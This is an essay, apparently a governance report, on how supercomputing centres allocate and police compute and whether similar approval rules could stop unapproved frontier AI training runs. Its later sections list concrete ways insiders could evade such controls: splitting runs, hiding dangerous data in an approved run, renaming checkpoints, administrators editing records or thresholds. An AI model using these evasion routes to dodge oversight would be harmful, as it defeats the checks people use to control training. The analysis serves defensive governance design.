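In the second case, CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, hired a contractor in January 2018 for data archiving and software support. He used servers and supercomputers he could reach through his job to mine about A$9,400 of cryptocurrency, which cost CSIRO at least A$76,000. According to the Australian Federal Police's *Sydney man sentenced for unlawful cryptocurrency mining using CSIRO supercomputers* (2020), CSIRO noticed a serious impairment of its systems and reported it immediately. Police searched the man's home in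 March 2018. He pleaded guilty and received a 15-month sentence to serve in the community, with 300 hours of community service.

CSIRO lost at least eight times what the contractor gained from mining, and in the NSF case the loss was at least 15 times the gain. Mining at such a loss makes sense only for someone who isn't paying for the machine or its electricity. CSIRO caught the contractor within weeks of hiring him, which is fairly encouraging about detection. But it caught him by noticing the effect on its systems, and it might have taken longer to notice a run that left them working normally.

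### Outsiders with stolen credentials

In May 2020, intruders used login credentials stolen from researchers to enter academic supercomputers across Europe. *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020), by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reports that nearly a dozen machines and data centres were affected. The real number may have been higher, because a Spiegel journalist quoted in Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers* counted at least nine attacks on supercomputers in Germany alone.

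One victim was ARCHER, then the UK's national supercomputer, at the University of Edinburgh. Its manufacturer, Cray, spotted signs of the intrusion after another site told it what to look for. *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report* (Simpson, Whiting and colleagues, 2020) dates the incident to 11 to 21 May. Staff took the service offline, reset every user's credentials, changed the administrators' credentials, restored the machine's own file systems to their earlier state and added monitoring. Routine account requests rose from 226 in April to 2,476 in May, mostly because everyone needed new credentials.

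The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) detected malicious activity and shut down on 14 May. Users had access again by 27 May, according to CSCS (2020). The centre kept producing forecasts for Switzerland's weather service throughout, as it had announced on 16 May.

The University of Bath had a much smaller machine, with about 400 users. *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (2026) is Davenport's candid account of leading the response there. The warning reached Bath late on 11 May, in a forwarded email with an uninformative subject line. Staff concluded on 13 May that intruders had compromised the machine. They took it offline and brought it back on 22 May. During the response, Davenport discovered that the university's mail system had been treating the team's emails about the incident as spam.

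Six years later, the motive is still uncertain. INCIBE and Computing both describe the attacks as cryptocurrency mining, but Davenport and others suspected that the mining might have been camouflage for something else. Edinburgh found no evidence that users' data was affected, according to the technology news site DIGIT. Bath had no evidence either way on whether the intruders had taken anything. Davenport says the academic community still doesn't know exactly how the attack worked.

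Three cases from 2026 also involve outsiders:

- **United States.** In November, Canada extradited a man accused of taking over university computers with an alleged partner, according to Kapko (2026), in *Officials extradite Canadian man to US for alleged cryptomining spree*. A grand jury had indicted both men, and the mining allegedly went on secretly for years, as Kovacs (2026), in *Canadian Extradited to US Over Cryptomining Hacks on University Supercomputers*, reports. These are charges, not convictions.
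- **South Africa.** Intruders breached Lengau, a national research supercomputer, in late May. The science minister blamed weaknesses in an ageing system, parts of which the original suppliers no longer fully support, according to Mzekandaba (2026), in *Cause of breach on SA’s supercomputer revealed*.
- **Japan.** RIKEN, the research institute that runs the Fugaku supercomputer, took it offline in November after hackers planted malware. Haslam (2026), in *Japan’s most powerful supercomputer may have been hacked*, first reported that the personal data of more than 4,000 users might be affected. Days later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Hackers infiltrate Japan's former world-leading Fugaku supercomputer*, put the number of users with stolen credentials above 4,500. RIKEN still didn't know what had left its network.

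A committee's approval of a project does not protect against an intruder who has a researcher's credentials, because the intruder gets the access the researcher was given after passing all the checks.

### Misuse that nobody finds

These cases can't show how common misuse is, because they include only what somebody noticed and made public. Suppose ten people misuse the machines at each of two centres. One centre watches closely and catches eight of them, while the other catches none. The second centre has the cleaner record, although its problem is worse because all ten people went undetected.

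The known cases are probably also unrepresentative. The three that involve approved users or employees are all about cryptocurrency mining, which is relatively easy to recognise once somebody looks, since hardly any research project has a reason to do it. An unapproved training run on a project that already trains AI models would use much the same software and chips as the approved work. To tell them apart, a reviewer might need to know what the training data was and how the team planned to use the model. A centre's success at catching miners is therefore weak evidence that it would catch an unapproved training run.

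### Administrators' powers

Some OLCF administrators have "root" privileges, meaning full control of a system, so they can read all data and log in as other users. They include the centre's own employees and authorised staff from its suppliers. OLCF generally won't let them give a user's files to anyone else unless the owner asks for a transfer or the centre suspects misuse, a crime or a security violation.

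Administrators need powers like these to repair a broken file system or investigate an intruder. But with these powers, an allocation doesn't limit them as it does other users. An administrator who logged in as the German scientist could submit a job under her name and charge it to her project. Someone with full control of the scheduler could also raise a project's balance or release a job waiting for approval.

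The table compares an administrator with the other two kinds of people who might misuse a machine. It assumes that the outsider has stolen only an ordinary user's credentials.

| Person | Do account checks help? | Does the allocation limit them? | Whose name is on the job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with stolen credentials | Very little, because the real owner passed them | Yes, to what the owner can use | The owner's |
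| Approved user | They may deter misuse | Yes | Their own |
| Administrator | Only the employer's own vetting | Not if they can change the records | Possibly someone else's |

Outsiders can sometimes move into the last row of the table. According to the Spiegel journalist, the intruders had root privileges in at least one of the German attacks in 2020.

An approval system that requires two people to agree can be no more secure than its records, because the requirement does not stop an administrator who can enter both approvals.

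### Logs, divided duties and audits

Centres keep logs of who connected and what they ran, and ARCHER's operators watched for malicious activity more closely after 2020. Logs are good evidence against ordinary users, who can't normally change them, but much weaker evidence against an administrator who controls the machine where they are stored. The usual remedy is to copy the logs immediately to a separate system run by different people.

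This is an example of separation of duties, dividing a sensitive task so that no one person can complete it alone. Some routine procedures at the public centres already work this way. At NERSC, a DOE manager decides on an award and the centre's staff set it up. ARCHER's operators put software updates and other system changes through a formal change-control process, although its main purpose may have been reliability. OLCF's user policies don't cover how the centre divides powers among its administrators, which isn't surprising in documents written for users.

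It also helps to have a second organisation looking at the machine. According to Davenport, the supplier Cray raised the alarm about Edinburgh's ARCHER after the Jülich centre in Germany warned the company's German office. Davenport criticises the lack of better channels, since Edinburgh learned of an international attack from a supplier rather than from another centre.

An outside audit goes further because the auditors don't answer to the people they examine. NSF OIG reports to the foundation's governing board and to Congress, not to NSF's managers. US law also requires a yearly review of each federal agency's information security. The inspector general hired an accounting firm, Kearney & Company, to carry out NSF's review for the 2017 financial year. Kearney found that NSF had fixed four of the previous year's five problems but had two new ones. In South Africa, an MP asked whether Lengau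 had received independently audited security upgrades after the breach.

Security audits like Kearney's mostly check whether systems are well protected. To find unapproved work, an auditor would have to compare a sample of jobs with the projects' proposals. Suppose the auditor picks 1% of jobs at random and always recognises misuse. A cryptocurrency miner who runs 100 jobs has about a 63% chance of being caught (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A three-day training run on Frontier takes six 12-hour jobs, so the chance of finding it is about 6%. The auditor would be much more likely to find the training run by examining every job above a certain size, but only after the run had finished.

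## Whether these rules would work inside an AI company

An auditor who finds an unapproved training run after it has finished can't stop anyone from using the model. To prevent such a run, a company has to control who can start it. Frontier AI companies have begun to describe how they do this, though in far less detail than the supercomputing centres do. Most of the public information concerns OpenAI, and some of it comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

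### How OpenAI divides its compute

OpenAI gives each team a compute budget and reassesses it every quarter, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). Researchers who start a new project between budget meetings can ask for extra "flex" compute, and executives decide whether they get it. This looks a little like a public centre's mix of scheduled awards and discretionary time, except that the executives also run the company and answer for its products.

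The best-documented dispute about these budgets concerns Superalignment, a team OpenAI set up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to that, and that executives routinely rejected its flex requests. OpenAI broke up the team in May 2024 and didn't respond to Kahn's questions. A later New Yorker investigation, summarised in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, put the team's share at 1–2%.

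One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%. If the company had secured 100 units of compute, the promise could have meant 20 units a year, for a total of 80 over four years, or 5 units a year, for a total of 20. It could also have meant 1 or 2 units a year at first, with most of the compute arriving in the fourth year. An INCITE award avoids this ambiguity because it specifies the machine, the number of node-hours and the dates, and any project member can look up the balance.

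The episode shows that OpenAI's executives could refuse requests for compute and often did. But they were dividing a scarce resource, much as INCITE's committee does, and the team they refused was working on safety, so the episode is weak evidence of whether they would refuse a run because it was dangerous.

Compute was still scarce in 2026. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman told Tae Kim that OpenAI's "most intense internal conversations" were about allocating it.

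### The checks OpenAI added in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had slowed its work on new models. It cited a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack skills. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (RL) on the company's latest models intended for release. In RL, a model practises tasks and learns from the scores it receives. The company also put its largest planned RL run on hold.

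After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its strongest models from running in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed these jobs one by one to decide which could resume. OpenAI also set a rule that staff should pause an activity if the company's monitoring software reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

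OpenAI went further in September with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that a team should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier RL run. The long-term goal is a safety case, a detailed, evidence-based argument about risk like those the aviation and nuclear industries use.

Bu Shuqing reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that before OpenAI approves a training run, someone from another team writes a "dissent report" that looks for weaknesses in the safety case, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. OpenAI is also supposed to have a plan ready for pausing all affected runs if a newly discovered problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case.

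The review described in OpenAI's guidelines is much closer to multi-person approval of a training run than anything at the public centres. The reviewers consider one run before it starts or continues, and a single objection is enough to stop it. But OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and there seems to be no public record of a veto.

In November the company added that it trains models in environments without internet access and can cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

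### The White House Accord and what remains unpublished

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also made commitments to the US government by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" here just means AI. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

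On 3 December the companies agreed that each would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026 to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum standards for its internal controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Companies that miss these deadlines face no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

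None of the reported commitments covers who must approve a training run. No frontier company appears to have published the size at which a run needs a second person's approval, or who can release a job that the scheduler is holding. OpenAI's rules for managing catastrophic risk don't specify these things either. OpenAI says its governance framework applies those rules to models it has released and, for some risks, to models it uses internally. A model still in training may be neither.

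### The argument from precedent

A company that wanted to borrow from the supercomputing centres could argue as follows:

1. Every large training run passes through a scheduler that can refuse it.
2. A written proposal gives reviewers enough information to judge the run.
3. The reviewers are independent of the people asking.
4. The company can bear the delay.
5. Losing access to compute is a real penalty for anyone who breaks the rules.

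If all five premises are true, the company can use methods that public centres have tested for decades to stop anyone from starting a dangerous run alone. Some of the premises are better supported than others.

### Control of the scheduler

The first premise is mostly right for very large runs. Some software has to find thousands of free accelerators and start the same program on all of them. Contrary Research reports that by 2021 OpenAI was running clusters of 7,500 nodes with Kubernetes, an open-source system for placing programs on machines. OpenAI also reviewed research jobs one by one in August 2026, which is good evidence that it can keep particular work off its machines.

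However, a company's jobs may not all go through one scheduler. The company might rent clusters from different cloud providers, each with its own scheduler, or give one team full control of a cluster for months. A rule that covers only the main scheduler would miss runs on other clusters. OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. Until the changes it announced in August, the company concentrated on the jobs it considered riskiest and didn't monitor every training run that used tools.

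The company could close much of this gap by comparing the accelerators it pays for with those its schedulers account for. If it rents 50,000 and the schedulers account for only 45,000, somebody can ask what the other 5,000 are doing. A large run would be hard to hide from that comparison, but one on 64 accelerators might go unnoticed. Administrators are another problem because they may be able to release a held job themselves.

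### What a written proposal can tell reviewers

In a proposal, a team can explain what a run is for, what data it uses, who will have access to the finished model and how the team will isolate and monitor it. None of this is on the form that a Frontier user fills in to submit a job. Even a short proposal would therefore greatly help reviewers decide whether to approve a run.

Reviewers can't reliably learn from a proposal what the model will be able to do. A physicist's program does the same kind of calculation on 5,000 nodes as on 500, so INCITE's reviewers can learn a lot from benchmarks. But a model trained with ten times as much compute may gain abilities that the smaller version lacked. OpenAI admits that this makes safety cases harder to write for AI than for aircraft or nuclear plants. It did not decide that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities until 7 August 2026, when it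 was already running the model, so no proposal written before training could have included that finding.

A company can avoid part of this problem by approving a run in stages. OpenAI is doing something similar by holding back its largest planned RL run while it trains and tests at a smaller scale. Staged approval works well if dangerous abilities develop gradually enough for someone to notice them between checks. If an ability appears suddenly, the reviewers learn about it too late, although they can still stop the team from using the model.

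The applicant may also lie. OpenAI's dissent report should be good at exposing a weak argument, but the colleague who writes it starts from what the training team has written. If an engineer describes a run as work on a coding assistant and then trains the model to break into banks, that colleague may have no reason to doubt the description. Someone has to compare the job with the proposal when the job starts, and again if anyone changes the data or settings, which the public centres rarely do.

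### Whether the reviewers are independent

INCITE's scientific reviewers work at many institutions, and most gain nothing if a particular project wins, whereas OpenAI's reviewers all work for OpenAI. The head of research may have approved the budget for the run and be counting on the result. Employees also often own shares, and Kahn's sources stayed anonymous partly because they feared losing their equity if they criticised the company.

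A veto gives the head of safety some protection, because they don't need to persuade the other two. But it is of little use if they can't risk using it. Kahn's sources said that Superalignment lost its only member with enough influence to argue for its compute when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left. Five of them said the team's access had worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted as a board member to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. Another said the problems had existed from the start. If the five are right, the safety team's compute depended partly on its leader's relationship with the chief executive, and a safety reviewer's ability to use a veto could depend on the same kind of relationship.

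The outside auditors that companies have promised to hire by the end of December might help by checking whether reviewers saw accurate information. Under OpenAI's existing guidelines, auditors should already have enough access to verify a safety case. But as far as the public terms show, they can't refuse a run. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a joint standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would be more independent than one company's staff, but all its founders want to train large models.

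OpenAI has proposed that all frontier developers be required to show that their safeguards work before their models pass agreed levels of ability. *OpenAI proposes shared safety rules for advanced AI* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't settle who would verify this. Until someone outside the companies can verify it, the third premise is the weakest of the five. A company could still improve matters by choosing a second approver who has a different boss from the applicant and whose bonus doesn't depend on the model's launch.

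### The cost of waiting

No AI company would accept INCITE's wait of seven and a half months between the proposal deadline and access, but a company that reviews one run at a time doesn't have to wait for competing proposals. A two-day review would add about 3% to the time a 60-day run takes, or nothing if it happened while the team was still preparing its data.

Two days can still be expensive. If 50,000 accelerators cost $2 each per hour (both numbers are invented), leaving them idle for two days would cost $4.8 million. The real loss would be much smaller because the company would have other jobs to run in the meantime.

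The more serious worry is competition. In Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win*, Brockman suggested that if the leading labs keep improving quickly and at a similar pace, the one with the most compute will win. A company that believes this will resent any rule that leaves compute unused. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI's August announcement came days after Anthropic insisted its own safeguards were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, and that both companies were preparing to go public. OpenAI later said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and argued that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

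Still, OpenAI did pause. It says that its new security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", yet the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, is dated 3 September, only 16 days after the announcement. OpenAI also accepts an ongoing need for monitoring, which takes roughly 20% of the compute that the monitored models use to run. A job that keeps 1,000 accelerators busy generating text and actions would need the equivalent of another 200 for monitoring. A two-day review of a few large runs is a small burden by comparison.

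This makes the fourth premise fairly plausible for a review of a few days, but less plausible for a refusal, which may deprive the company of a whole model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of occasional decisions to slow down. A reviewer would probably find it easier to refuse a run if rival companies had to follow the same rule.

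### Losing access as a penalty

For most AI researchers, losing compute would be a serious punishment. Brockman told Kim that every team at OpenAI has people whose productivity depends directly on how much compute they have. The Superalignment team got far less than it expected and had to give up some of its more ambitious ideas.

But the threat works only on people who want to keep doing research at the company, not on someone who plans to steal a model and leave. A company might also hesitate to cut off the team that builds its main product, just as a supercomputing centre might hesitate to close its most productive project. Oak Ridge deals with this by making some penalties, such as those for late reports, nearly automatic.

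A company has stronger penalties than a supercomputing centre, since it can dismiss people and take legal action. These should deter most employees, but the company can impose them only after the run. The fifth premise therefore supports the other rules but cannot replace them.

### A researcher who starts an unapproved run

Suppose an engineer at an AI company wants to train a model to attack computer networks, for reasons that nobody else at the company would accept. The engineer has a valid account and belongs to a team with plenty of compute. They plan to adapt one of the company's existing models on 1,000 accelerators for ten days, using 240,000 accelerator-hours.

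Under Frontier's rules, the engineer could start at once, as the German scientist could. If every run of this size needed a second approval, the scheduler would hold the job, and the engineer would have to write a false proposal and get it past a reviewer who has no reason to help. The reviewer would be independent enough in this case, because an ordinary engineer can't promote or dismiss someone on another team.

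Rules borrowed from the supercomputing centres, with the second approval added, would probably stop this attempt or force the engineer to change it. The engineer could make the run smaller, split it into pieces or ask a friendly administrator for help. More cleverly, the engineer could add the dangerous data to a large run that reviewers had already approved. The job name and number of accelerators shown in the scheduler would stay the same. A company would catch this only if it kept a record of the approved data and settings and refused to start any job that didn't match it.

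### A chief executive who orders one

Now suppose the chief executive wants the same model. The chief executive can tell the head of research to approve the run, without having to deceive the scheduler, and can replace the head of safety if they veto it. The chief executive could also use the emergency procedure or tell the infrastructure team to turn the check off for a week. The penalties don't apply either, because nobody below the chief executive can take away the chief executive's access to the company's compute.

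At the public centres, some of the authority behind the allocation rules comes from outside. A director at Oak Ridge who wanted to give INCITE time to a friend would face a committee with members from Argonne, DOE's power to refuse projects and a federal law that requires competitive review. An AI company's internal rules have no similar backing unless its board, a regulator or a contract provides it.

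The board is the obvious candidate to enforce these rules, but OpenAI's history isn't reassuring. Its board fired chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, the staff rebelled, and the company soon rehired him. Several of the directors who had removed him then left the board. The board's legal power to dismiss him was not enough on its own. The episode also shows that employees can have a good deal of power when many of them refuse to accept a decision. A large training run needs engineers, data specialists and security staff, and some of them might refuse an order to skip a review.

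Approval rules would make that refusal more likely, because the chief executive would have to ask particular people to break a written rule, and the logs may record who agreed. Without such rules, an order to start a run looks like any other instruction. Under the accord, an independent board committee should review the company's compliance by the end of January, and it could ask to see every exception. That might deter a chief executive who cares about the board's opinion, but it wouldn't stop one who controls the board.

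### How large the runs are

The amounts of computing involved also affect how well the precedents fit. An INCITE award can be converted into arithmetic operations, the usual measure of an AI training run, with this formula:

operations = node-hours × accelerators per node × 3,600 seconds × peak speed × utilisation

The calculation here assumes that each of the four accelerators on a Frontier node has a peak speed of 383 teraFLOP/s (383 trillion operations a second) for the 16-bit numbers common in AI training, and that a training run achieves 35% of this. The average INCITE award on Frontier for 2026 was 827,000 node-hours, according to Berrill and colleagues:

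827,000 × 4 × 3,600 × (383 × 10¹²) × 0.35 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations

INCITE awarded 37 million node-hours on Frontier to 50 projects, an average of 740,000 each, and using that average would lower the result to 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations. The full 37 million node-hours come to about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. If a team achieved only half the assumed utilisation, all these results would be half as large.

No developer seems to have published an operation count for its largest 2026 model, and current outside estimates are hard to find, so the table uses an older model and two legal thresholds. Meta gave the figure for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in 2024. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to models above 10²⁶.

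| | Operations | Average Frontier awards needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average INCITE award on Frontier, 2026 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| EU threshold | 10²⁵ | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 24 |
| All INCITE awards on Frontier, 2026 | 7 × 10²⁵ | 45 |
| California threshold | 10²⁶ | 63 |

A run at California's threshold would take about 52 million node-hours on Frontier, or every node for more than seven months. INCITE couldn't approve it even by giving one team its entire yearly share of the machine. An INCITE award is worth several million dollars, while OpenAI spent about $3 billion on training compute in 2024, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected.

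The difference makes individual approval easier in one respect. INCITE had to judge 142 proposals for 2026, each covering many jobs. A company can do only a few runs at the largest scale, so its reviewers could spend weeks on each and still read far fewer documents. They would also have to consider the experiments that lead up to a big run, which Epoch AI calls "derisking runs" and counts separately from the final one.

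But the legal thresholds are much too high to catch a determined insider. A discretionary award of 20,000 node-hours on Frontier is enough to adapt many existing models, yet it provides only about 4 × 10²² operations, less than a two-thousandth of California's threshold. A company rule requiring approval only for runs above 10²⁶ operations would not stop the engineer in the earlier example.

### An adapted scheme

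The scheme below uses invented numbers to illustrate how a company might combine these rules. It counts accelerator-hours on chips like Frontier's. A company with faster chips would need to convert its hours into operations first. Otherwise, each limit would allow more computation whenever the company moved to faster hardware.

| Rule | In this example | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Standing budget | Each team can use 40,000 accelerator-hours a month on small jobs | ACCESS's light review of small requests |
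| Approval threshold | Approval once related jobs total 100,000 accelerator-hours | ACCESS's rule of one project per grant |
| Second approver | A named person outside the requesting team must agree | The resource provider's right to decline an ACCESS exchange |
| Expiry | Approval ends if the run hasn't started within 30 days | ACCESS's forfeiture of unused time |
| Emergency route | Two people can approve 24 hours of computing, with a full review within a week | The COVID-19 consortium's continuous review |
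| Staged release | The team gets more compute only after evaluators from another team have tested the saved model | ACCESS's progress reports |

Suppose a team wants to train a model on 5,000 accelerators for 50 days, which takes 6 million accelerator-hours. The team leader and a named approver from another part of the company sign the proposal on 1 March, and the approval lapses if the run hasn't started by 31 March. The scheduler first releases 600,000 accelerator-hours, enough for five days. Evaluators from another team then test the saved model. If the results are acceptable, the two signatories release 2.4 million for the next 20 days and, after another test, 3 million for the last 25. If each test takes a day and the run pauses for it, the run takes 52 days instead of 50.

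Oak Ridge's soft limits wouldn't work here. The job has to stop at 600,000 accelerator-hours even if the chips would otherwise sit idle.

The standing budget lets people try out ideas without asking anyone, but it is also the easiest part of the scheme to abuse. With 40,000 accelerator-hours, a team could adapt a fairly capable model in one month, so size alone is a poor test of whether a job needs approval. A company could also require approval for any job, however small, that trains its most capable models or uses particularly dangerous data. OpenAI already takes a similar approach to security, applying its strictest rules to all work involving Astra or its cyber models.

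Counting related jobs together is meant to stop a team from splitting a run. If the team spends its whole monthly budget on one model, it reaches 80,000 accelerator-hours by the end of the second month. The scheduler holds its jobs partway through the third, when the total reaches 100,000. The company has to know which jobs are related, so it could count together every job that loads the same saved model or one derived from it. California's law similarly includes later fine-tuning in a model's total.

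This count will still miss some connections. An engineer could copy a saved model outside the tracking system and rename it. Two teams could train separate models and combine them later, or a team could train one model on another's answers without loading its files. ACCESS has the same problem when students in one laboratory apply separately for what is really a single project.

OpenAI already has a second-approver rule for some internal permissions. It says its AccessManager system requires several people to approve an employee's request for certain roles. If such a rule fails, the likely cause is habit, since an approver who has agreed to 50 harmless requests in a row may not read the 51st. A dissent report for the largest runs would help, because someone would have to write down what could go wrong, but writing one for every request just above the threshold would take too long.

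AccessManager also makes permissions for sensitive resources expire unless someone renews them. If approvals for training runs expire, an engineer can't use last year's approval after the model, the data or the company's view of the risks has changed. Expiry could also push a team to start a run before it is ready, as pullback can at the public centres. The company should make it easy to reapply, and staff shouldn't hold a lapsed approval against the team.

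The emergency route might be useful if the company had to retrain a model overnight to fix a serious flaw while customers were using it. A 24-hour run on 5,000 accelerators uses 120,000 accelerator-hours. After 24 hours, the scheduler stops the job unless the team has obtained a normal approval. Teams will be tempted to call ordinary deadlines emergencies, particularly before a product launch. The later review should therefore be done by people who didn't approve the emergency run, and the board committee should see how often each team uses the route. Even so, a harmful run that takes less than a day will finish before the review begins.

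Staged release addresses a different problem, that reviewers may approve a run in good faith but be wrong about what it will produce. ACCESS relies on the PI's own account of the work. Under staged release, the evaluators test the saved model themselves, which makes it harder for the team to hide an unwelcome result. But they can find only the abilities they test for, and the model may already be dangerous after the first 600,000 accelerator-hours. A smaller first stage would reduce the risk of the model becoming dangerous before it is first tested, but would mean more interruptions.

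Someone also has to be able to change the threshold, but if the head of research can raise it from 100,000 accelerator-hours to 10 million by editing a settings file, one person can disable most of the scheme. A change should need at least as many approvals as a large run, and the board committee should hear about it before it takes effect. An administrator with full control of the scheduler could still make the change alone, so the company would have to keep a copy of the settings on a system the administrator can't alter and compare the two daily.
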